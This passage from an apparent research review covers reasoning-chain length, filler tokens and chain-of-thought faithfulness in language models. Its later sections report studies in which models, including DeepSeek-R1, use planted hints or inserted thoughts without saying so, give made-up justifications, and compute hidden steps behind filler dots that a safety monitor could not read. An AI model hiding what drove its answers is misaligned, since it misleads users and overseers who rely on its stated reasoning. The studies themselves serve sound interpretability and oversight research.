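The right answers also changed direction less often. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. On maths problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of these words in right answers and 352 in wrong ones. Among answers of similar length, right answers still had fewer of them in almost all cases, the exception being R1-0528 on maths.

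The team also had QwQ-32B write ten solutions to each of the 1,000 questions used to train s1-32B, then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, the longest or a random solution to each. The model trained on the shortest solutions averaged 57.9 on the maths contests, compared with 56.3 for random solutions and 56.0 for the longest. It used 6% fewer thinking tokens than the model trained on random ones. This effect is far smaller than the gaps in the first table. Some of it may come from better data, since the shortest solutions to a question are also more likely to be right.

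### The argument for a best length

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect accuracy to rise with length and then fall. A model can work out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 in six steps of one addition each or two steps of three additions each. Using more steps makes each one easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

If a chain has N steps, the chance that it ends in the right answer is roughly

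A(N) = [(1 − σ)(1 − E)]ᴺ

where σ is the chance that the model sets up a step wrongly, for example by miscopying what is left of the sum, and E is the chance that it gets the step's result wrong. Making the chain longer lowers E, because each step has less to do. But it also raises the power N, and σ doesn't shrink to make up for it.

Suppose a sum has 24 additions and σ is 1%. For a weaker model, let E be 0.1% times the square of the number of additions in a step. For a stronger one, let it be a quarter of that. These numbers are invented, but the formula then gives the following chances of a right answer:

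| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 42% | 85% |
| 2 | 12 | 72% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 93% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 12 | 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 24 | 1 | 77% | 78% |

The weaker model does best with eight steps and the stronger one with four. A longer sum would push both peaks towards more steps.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers they trained on such sums. They also applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned to solve sums with 24 additions in chains of various lengths. It came to favour five steps, which gave 96% accuracy, over 24 steps, which gave 68%, even though the reward had no term for length. This may explain why R1-Zero's answers grew while answers in other training runs shrank. R1-Zero could have started below its best length and the other models above theirs, with training moving each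 towards its best length.

To test real models, the team had the Qwen2.5 Instruct series write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard problems from MATH. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model was up to 40 points more accurate at its best length than at its longest. That gap is probably overstated, because the team picked the best length after seeing the scores, and with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, some length will do well by luck.

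Other papers have found similar peaks. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at a "critical length" across ten tasks and a range of models. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length for four Qwen2.5 base models rose steadily from school arithmetic to the hardest MATH problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a different theory, and again it is shorter for more capable models. But that paper found no single best length for AIME, because AIME problems vary so much in difficulty.

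The formula has no term for repairing a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the chain and every added step is a new risk. A model that rereads its work and fixes most of its errors doesn't face the same trade-off, and longer chains may be safer for it. The Qwen2.5 Instruct models in the test are not reasoning models, and they did best with only 4 to 14 steps, depending on the model's size. Wu and colleagues therefore make a good case against cutting a derivation into needlessly small pieces, but their argument applies much less to the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model uses for second attempts.

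### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse as their chains of thought get longer. In one task, the prompt begins with something like "You have an apple and an orange", continues with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2.

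The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they prompted the model to use a specified amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens. In the natural set-up, they specified no length, sampled five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the natural set-up fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. In the controlled set-up, where the prompt set the length, asking for more reasoning made little difference, so length may not have caused R1's errors. R1 may have taken the probabilities seriously in some attempts, making those attempts both long and wrong. The evidence of harm is clearer for the closed model Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy dropped from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% even in the controlled set-up.

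The open-weight models gave mixed results on the other tasks:

- When the distractions were pieces of Python code instead of probabilities, R1's accuracy stayed roughly the same at all lengths.
- Some questions imitated famous puzzles. One gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. R1 got worse with more reasoning in both set-ups. Its chains often named the puzzle and then tried to solve that instead.
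- Models predicted students' grades from their habits. R1 did worse when the prompt asked for more reasoning, while Qwen3-32B did better. Adding a few students with known grades to the prompt largely removed the problem.
- On logic-grid puzzles, all models did worse in their longer natural answers, and R1's accuracy fell the most. The shortest answers worked through the clues in order. The longest tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting steps that were right.

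Longer reasoning did no harm on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, even on a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added, so distractions alone aren't enough to cause the failures. Gema and colleagues built most of their tasks to bring out these failures, so the results can't be used to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. The results do show that a model given an easy question and plenty of room to reason may abandon the obvious answer.

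### Models write more when they are struggling

A hard question makes a model write more and also makes it more likely to fail, so long answers will tend to be wrong more often than short ones even if their length does no harm. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found this pattern and gives question difficulty as the likely reason. If that is right, shortening the chains may not correct the wrong answers.

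*The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy in OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini falls as chains grow, even after controlling for question difficulty, though it falls less in the stronger models. Hassid and colleagues used a stricter control by comparing answers to the same question. But attempts at one question can also differ in difficulty. A model that happens to start with a good idea finishes quickly and is usually right. After a bad start, it has to search for a better idea and may not find one, so the bad start can cause both the long chain and the wrong answer.

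*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from such data. It found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 change approach more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and argues that they abandon promising approaches too soon, so a long wrong answer contains several attempts that each ended too early.

The objection is compatible with short-m@k, which only has to pick out good answers, because a short chain can be a sign of a good answer without being the cause. But it undermines a common inference from Hassid's results, that forcing a model to write less would make it more accurate. Writing less wouldn't fix a bad start, and it would leave the model less room to recover.

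In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested the objection directly. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times. For each model, they looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan but in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, reading the answers with all numbers masked. Both answers in each pair were the model's own unedited output.

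For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the correlation between length and accuracy across all answers was −0.252, which looks like overthinking. Among pairs of answers that shared a plan, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The table gives the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points. Wang and Reid repeated the matching with a second judge to check that the result didn't depend on the first.

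| Models | Plans matched by a Qwen model | Plans matched by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, were the only group to gain from length with both judges. Models that other teams trained from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, gained nothing, so the effect seems specific to the weights DeepSeek released. On GSM8K, some weaker models without a long mode also did better with longer answers. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points, and Qwen3-0.6B, with thinking off, gained 4.6.

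Wang and Reid then had a model label what the longer answer in each pair contained that the shorter one didn't, without telling it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer answer was the correct one than when the shorter one was. Checking was more common when the longer answer was correct, both in the R1-Distill models and in other reasoning models. For the R1-Distill models, substituting a result back into the problem was also more common in those cases. Wang and Reid conclude that the function of the extra tokens matters, rather than their number.

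This weakens the claim that length does harm, but it supports the claim that much of it is waste. If one answer is 50% longer than another with the same plan and no more accurate, the extra length was wasted. There are two reasons for caution. Most reasoning models already solve more than 90% of MATH-500, so a longer answer has few errors to correct. Wang and Reid also matched plans, which excluded cases where a model drops a failing plan and finds a better one, and that may be the most valuable thing a long chain can do.

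In another experiment, they did change the text. Four models, three of them from the Qwen3 family, solved problems from eight tests. A language model rewrote each solution in a concise and a wordy version, keeping the same facts and calculations. The tested model then read the question and one of the versions, with the numbers masked, and had to give the answer.

The wordy version usually helped by one to four points. In a second run with stricter masking, on four sets of maths problems, the gain was typically about three times as large. Wang and Reid's explanation is that a terse solution without its numbers is little more than symbols, while a wordy one still shows what to add to what. The effect varied widely between tasks. The wordy version raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 27.6 points on a task about joining letters, but lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6 points on one about tracking coin flips.

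In a related experiment with six models, Wang and Reid padded the concise version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Real reasoning of similar length gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version. This extends Wei and colleagues' result with the row of dots to newer models and to readable filler. But these models were continuing texts they wouldn't have written themselves, so the effects may differ in size for a model's own chains.

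### Questions a model solves some of the time

Length seems to matter most on questions near the edge of a model's ability. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted GSM8K and MATH-500 problems by how often Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters solved them. For questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when an answer was about as long as the average correct answer to that question, and lower when it was much shorter or longer. For easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length.

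Some of that flatness is unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary with length on questions that a model always or never solves. The curves also come from answers whose length the model determined, so the peak may again reflect whether an answer started well or badly.

But the result is relevant to a common rule for saving tokens, which is to give easy questions few tokens and the hardest ones the most. If a model has almost no chance of answering a question correctly, thousands more tokens of the same kind of reasoning probably won't help. A better rule would use those tokens on questions the model sometimes gets right.

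He and colleagues also trained models with a reward that subtracted a small amount for each token. Qwen3-1.7B then wrote less on questions of all difficulties, and its accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously solved only some of the time. Brevity may not have caused the improvement, because the training also rewarded correct answers, and reinforcement learning without the penalty might have had the same effect.

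Rewards based on length also had side effects. When the reward favoured shorter answers, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank at first but grew again later in training, mainly because the wrong ones became longer and less coherent. Models rewarded for long answers increasingly repeated the same reasoning.

The team's own method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of each GRPO group of answers. It then rewards brevity if the shorter half was more accurate, length if the longer half was, and neither if they tied. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised pass@1 by up to four points on a 2026 maths contest. After training with this method, Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens on average than before.

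### How much reasoning can go?

Irrelevant text in the prompt can greatly shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare in front of maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 shrank from 8,003 tokens to 3,762 in thinking mode, while its replies in non-thinking mode shrank only from 1,664 to 1,348. The chains contained at most a brief remark that the plays were irrelevant.

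The shorter chains mostly left out checking. In Qwen3-32B, the part of the chain before the first candidate answer became 12% shorter, and the part after it 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also took chains that were almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "wait" about half as often.

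The experiment is therefore a rough test of how much the extra checking helps. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. IMOAnswerBench is a set of 400 olympiad problems.

| Test | Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28,771) | 67.8 (16,415) |
| IMOAnswerBench | Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9,240) | 67.0 (6,252) |
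| IMOAnswerBench | gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24,180) | 64.0 (11,876) |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 (12,364) | 82.1 (6,939) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 (3,638) | 82.6 (2,047) |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 (10,762) | 57.6 (3,711) |

On GPQA Diamond, Qwen and Gemma's reasoning shrank by about 44% but their scores fell by only 1.5 to 3 points, so most of the missing text can't have contributed much to accuracy. Scores fell more on olympiad problems, and in a closer test of 30 problems, the drop was mainly on the medium and hard ones. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also got shorter, and its GPQA score collapsed. The plays may also have hurt accuracy in other ways, in which case the missing reasoning mattered even less than the table suggests.

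*PaceReasoner* takes the cuts almost to zero. Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PaceReasoner*, trained small models to answer well with practically no written steps. A model answers each question several times, sometimes with reasoning and sometimes without. The software takes the most common answer among the reasoned replies as probably right and rewards direct replies that match it. Training therefore needs no answer key. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets:

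| Test | With reasoning | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 (92) | 80.2 (12) |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 (168) | 36.9 (51) |
| MATH-500 | 77.2 (450) | 39.8 (15) |
| GSM8K | 93.7 (174) | 39.1 (19) |

The direct replies matched the reasoned ones on commonsense questions and GPQA, but solved fewer than half as many school maths problems. The GPQA result doesn't show that long chains are useless on that benchmark, because the reasoned replies were short chains, averaging a few hundred tokens. Their GPQA score was also far below the 59.1% that Qwen3-8B reaches in its normal thinking mode.

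Jia and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions they tested it on, though without the answers, so it could have memorised the majority answer to each of GPQA's 198 questions. But memorising explains only a little of the result, because a model trained on the commonsense questions instead still scored 34.7% on GPQA with direct replies, up from 11.6% before training. The score before training was below the 25% that guessing would give, so much of that gain may come from the model learning to reply in the required format.

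## The view that the written steps are not the reasoning

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a chain of thought describes how the model gets its answer, which arguments about whether it is too long usually assume. They want researchers to call the text by the neutral term "intermediate tokens" instead of "thoughts" or a "reasoning trace". They agree that these tokens raise accuracy, but deny that a user can read them to learn how the model reached its answer or whether to trust it.

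This view holds that the text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, and that it can leave out something that determined the answer. Researchers test the first claim by corrupting the chains and the second by planting hints.

### Why an "aha" may mean little

R1-style training doesn't check whether the written steps are valid. Kambhampati and colleagues think the steps resemble human scratch work because the model learned from a great deal of human writing. They argue that after R1 writes "aha", its next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input, whereas a person says "aha" because something has just changed in their mind.

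That last argument shows that the word "aha" alone is poor evidence of an insight, but it doesn't show that no insight occurred. Something in the earlier pass made "aha" a likely next token, and it could have been the detection of an error.

The group also reports two studies with human participants. In one, people who saw a model's chain or a summary of it accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw only the answer. In the other, R1's long chains were the best training material for smaller models, but participants rated them the least interpretable.

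Kambhampati and colleagues also say that teaching R1-Zero to write readable English made it less accurate. DeepSeek's scores only partly support this, because R1's later training restored the accuracy it had lost on AIME.

They accept that some passages may happen to correspond to real reasoning, and they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model itself. They tentatively suggest that a reasoning model learns during training to extend its prompt with text that makes a correct answer to the given question more likely, whether or not a person could make sense of that text.

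### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Thousands of words of ordinary English are hard to check for validity, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a program can check every step. The model receives a maze on a 30 × 30 grid and has to write a path from the start to the goal.

The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly closes the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. Every operation becomes a short line of text. For example, `create 4 7 c3 c9` adds the cell at position (4, 7), which is 3 steps from the start and an estimated 9 from the goal.

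The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group of models learned from only the maze and the path. A second group also learned to write the A* search steps before the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the steps between mazes, so each example had a correct path but steps from an unrelated maze.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type for which the model wrote a working path. The first three types have no loops, and the last two look more like caves.

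| Training mazes | Text before the path | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct search | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Another maze's search | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct search | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Another maze's search | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

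The models trained on shuffled searches never wrote a valid search, yet they mostly did as well as the models trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better. They beat the model that wrote no search by more than 70 points on Wilson mazes. Their steps described a different maze, so the models can't have used them to work out the path.

Even models trained on correct searches sometimes found a working path after an invalid search, and this happened more often on harder mazes. In a smaller experiment, a valid search preceded 88% of the working paths on mazes as hard as those in training, but only 52% on the hardest mazes.

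Reinforcement learning could widen the gap. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the models trained on mazes with random walls. The correct-search model's accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its working paths that followed a valid search fell from 81% to 43%. On Wilson mazes, GRPO raised accuracy to 99.5% for the shuffled-search model but only 89.6% for the correct-search model.

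The length of the search was also a poor guide to difficulty. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer searches when A* needed more steps. But when the researchers removed the walls around the start and the goal, which makes the problem trivial, the Wilson model, whose training data included no such grids, solved only 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it ran out of space. R1's replies to sums like 1 + 1 may also be short partly because those sums are familiar.

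### Does this hold for pretrained models?

A small model trained only on mazes has no other knowledge to draw on, so its behaviour may not carry over to a large language model. Valmeekam and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search written in English:

| Text before the path | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
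| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct search | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Another maze's search | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They consider these results largely consistent with the first experiment, because the model trained on shuffled searches did far better than the untrained one, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone brought the same improvement, and adding shuffled searches lowered the score on the drunkard's-walk mazes by 23 points. Correct searches raised the score on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and every working path there followed a valid search. So the content of the steps did seem to matter in the pretrained model.

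The task is also unusual because its answer is itself a sequence of steps. Even if a model's search is useless, the model can still work out the path cell by cell as it writes the answer. It can't do this on a maths problem whose answer is a single number.

### Dots in place of steps

If irrelevant text can help, it may be because it gives the model more computation before it answers. An extreme version replaces the chain with a row of dots. LaMDA gained nothing from dots in 2022, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use them.

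In a problem called 3SUM, the model sees a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, in the list 14, 52, 37, 69, the numbers 14, 37 and 69 qualify because 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 7 + 9 = 20. With lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a small transformer reached 100% accuracy when it had dots before the answer and 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately.

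The dots helped only after special training, in which half of the examples had written steps instead of dots. These steps listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order. No sum depended on another, so the model could learn to compute them all at once, one at each dot. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. When the written steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most real chains, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs.

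Dots give a model more room for parallel work, but unlike written results, they don't raise the theoretical limit on how many steps it can carry out in sequence, no matter how many dots there are.

Large models no longer need the special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and the place for its answer. The prompt included five worked examples with the same filler. These are the percentages of correct answers:

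| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2.5 | 39 | 48 |
| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Solve a short system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |
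| Solve a short system of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

The researchers gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, an empty thinking block, so it could do useful work in non-thinking mode without leaving a readable record. The effect isn't universal, since a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on a letter puzzle but nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues then looked for the hidden computation with the logit lens, which turns a model's internal state at a given layer into the word it would predict from that state. When the model had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

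To test whether the model used this information, they paired questions that differed only in the fact to recall, and copied the model's internal states at the dots from the first question to the second. The model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases, and that answer became much more likely overall.

The same method gives some evidence that the steps in an ordinary chain match the model's computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared in its internal state right before the model wrote it down. This evidence comes from only one task, where the worked examples kept every chain in the same format.

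### Wrong digits and broken order

In another set of experiments, researchers damaged the chains that a capable model learns from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, all of them with correct answers. They then repeated the training with altered chains. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024:

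| Training chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, only the final solution left | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

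Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain matters and that the content of each step hardly matters. A model can learn from chains containing errors like "1 + 1 = 3", but not from chains of sensible steps in the wrong order. A model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its replies with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

The conclusion goes too far in one respect, because accuracy collapsed when all the digits were random. Chains with wrong final answers may also contain many correct steps.

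More importantly, this experiment tests which chains a model can learn from. Qwen2.5-32B could already do arithmetic, so it could learn from damaged chains to check and backtrack, and still write the right digits when it solved a new problem. The result doesn't show that a model's own steps can be wrong without harming its answer.

The experiment in the last row is the closest to the shuffled mazes, but it had the opposite result. Training on steps from other problems left the model worse than it was before. One difference is that each shuffled maze came with a complete search, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems, so a chain could contain a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Valmeekam and colleagues also found that small models did worse with a mixture of correct and shuffled searches than with either kind alone. Consistency of form may matter in both experiments.

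A middle position is that the steps carry information the model needs, but not necessarily through their English meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training chains and found that the stored results mattered more than complete sentences. On multiplication of five-digit numbers, a model did even better when it stored each intermediate number in a single unreadable token. On other problems with larger numbers, the unreadable tokens did worse. *State over Tokens* (2025) develops this idea into a general account in which the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next and don't necessarily mean what they would in English.

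### Planted hints

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps describe what produced the answer. Nobody can observe this directly in a large model, so researchers test it by giving the model a multiple-choice question with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it and should appear in a faithful chain of thought.

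Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases in that study where it had used one. *Lie to Me* repeated the test with different hints and got 74.8%. It gives three likely reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and its judge counted a broader range of remarks as acknowledgment. Because the result depends so much on the method, neither figure is a fixed property of R1.

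Reasoning models seem to acknowledge hints more often than other models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the hint was a black square that marked the right answer in several examples and then appeared next to an option in the test question. When DeepSeek's reasoning model switched to the marked option, it mentioned the square 25% of the time, compared with 3% for the best non-reasoning model.

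Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the thinking block with the answer that follows it. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, which produced about 35,000 responses. In 10,506 of them the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. All of the following percentages are shares of those 10,506 responses:

| Where the hint appears | Share |
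|---|---|
| Thinking block and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking block only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The often-quoted 55.4% therefore applies only to replies that ended on the wrong option the hint suggested, not to all replies. Some of these replies may be ordinary mistakes, because the definition doesn't require that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

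The figure mainly reflects the answer text. Many answers were a single letter, which left no room to mention a hint. None of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned a hint, but 93% of its thinking blocks did. When the thinking of Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a hint, the answer usually did too. The shares with a mention only in the thinking were 19.6% and 23.7%, respectively.

Some of the longer answers gave misleading explanations, which is worse than giving none. In one case, R1 was asked about diabetic patients with catheters, and its thinking block gave a medical reason for option B. The hint pointed to D, and R1's answer argued for D with a medical explanation that had not appeared in the thinking block.

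By this measure, the thinking block did rather well, mentioning the hint in 88% of cases. That number may be too high, because Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning. A chain can also mention a hint without stating that the hint determined the answer.

Longer chains were about as likely to mention the hint as shorter ones. The median chain had 4,832 tokens when both texts mentioned it, 4,276 when only the thinking block did, and 4,348 when neither did. All of these are long chains, so the comparison doesn't show whether thinking mode is more faithful than non-thinking mode.

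Omitting a hint is also limited evidence about whether the other steps in the chain affected the answer. A model can need every written step of a physics problem to narrow down the options, then choose among the remaining ones based on the professor's opinion. Its chain would be unfaithful because it left out that opinion, but the other steps would still have contributed to the answer.

Hints also let the model answer without writing any steps. It can copy option C from a remark in the prompt, and leaving the remark out of its written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. On a problem that it can't solve without writing, it has to include the information in what it writes. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), as reported by Brauer and colleagues, similarly argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models find it hard to hide what they are doing from a safety monitor that reads it.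 But the filler experiments show that large models can do a few steps without writing them, so the argument applies only to tasks that require more steps than that.

### Which steps the answer depends on

The most direct test is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into DeepSeek-R1's thinking block. Before the insertion, R1 included the targeted item in 99.7% of its answers. Afterward, it did so in 43.6% when the inserted reason was plausible and 26.4% when it was extreme, so the text in the block clearly affected the answers. When R1 accounted for its answers, it disclosed the inserted reasoning in only 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the extreme ones.

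Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed steps instead. They studied five open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500 and a second set of competition problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with its chain but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without it, so the chain had to be contributing to the correct answers.

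The researchers first cut each chain at the earliest point from which the model could reliably give the right answer, which removed most of the later checking. They also removed any sentence that gave away the answer by itself. Then they removed as many of the remaining sentences as they could while the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. The shortened chain also had to be text that the model was fairly likely to write.

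On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences were enough, depending on the model and the test. The model nearly always failed with no chain and nearly always succeeded with about a quarter of this part of the chain. So the written steps carried information the model needed, but it could do without most of the sentences if it had the rest. Several different selections of sentences may have worked, since removing sentences in random order left only slightly more of them in most cases.

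A reader would have trouble picking out the important sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the whole chain up to the sentence being judged, could tell important sentences from removable ones at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier that read the reasoning model's internal activations was right at least 80% of the time, without seeing any later text. These results from Nikankin and colleagues support part of Kambhampati and colleagues' case. The text matters to the model, but a user can't easily see from it what the answer depends on.

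A sentence that can be removed afterwards may still have helped the model reach its answer. Suppose a model tries one method, reaches a dead end and then finds a better method. The failed attempt can be removed once the better method is on the page, but the model might not have found that method without it. A developer therefore can't work out from the 18% to 31% how short the chain could have been.

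Late steps appear to matter less than early ones. Young cites Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), who found that tokens have a diminishing effect on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of the chain. Young also cites Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose readings of internal activations suggest that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing. This fits the evidence of waste on easy questions. It is harder to reconcile with Wang and Reid's finding that extra checking accompanied correct answers, unless the useful checks mostly come before the model settles on an answer.

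Deleting text also tests only the effect of the text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) proposes disturbing the computation behind a step instead, by changing some of the model's parameters and measuring how much its confidence in the answer shifts. If the computation can differ from what is written, as it does with dots, this test could detect computation that the text doesn't show.

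## The view that long reasoning draws on ability the model already had

Supporters of this view think a model can already solve many hard problems, though unreliably, before anyone trains it to write long chains of thought. They think the training makes successful attempts more common but adds little new ability. This seems plausible because some models need very little training. Muennighoff and colleagues turned an ordinary Qwen model into a reasoning model with 1,000 worked solutions and 26 minutes of training, which can't have taught it much mathematics.

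Researchers usually test this view by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. If the model solves a problem even once in 200 attempts before training, it already has the ability in some form.

### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. To estimate pass@k for a problem, a researcher samples n answers, counts the c right ones, and computes

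pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose that 2 answers out of 10 are right and k is 3. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to pick three wrong answers and C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick any three, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@1 is only 20%.

Now suppose a test has two problems. The base model gets each of them right in 2 attempts out of 10. After training, the model gets one problem right 9 times out of 10 and never solves the other. These invented numbers give the following averages:

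| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 78% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model can solve both.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and maths problems with pictures. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

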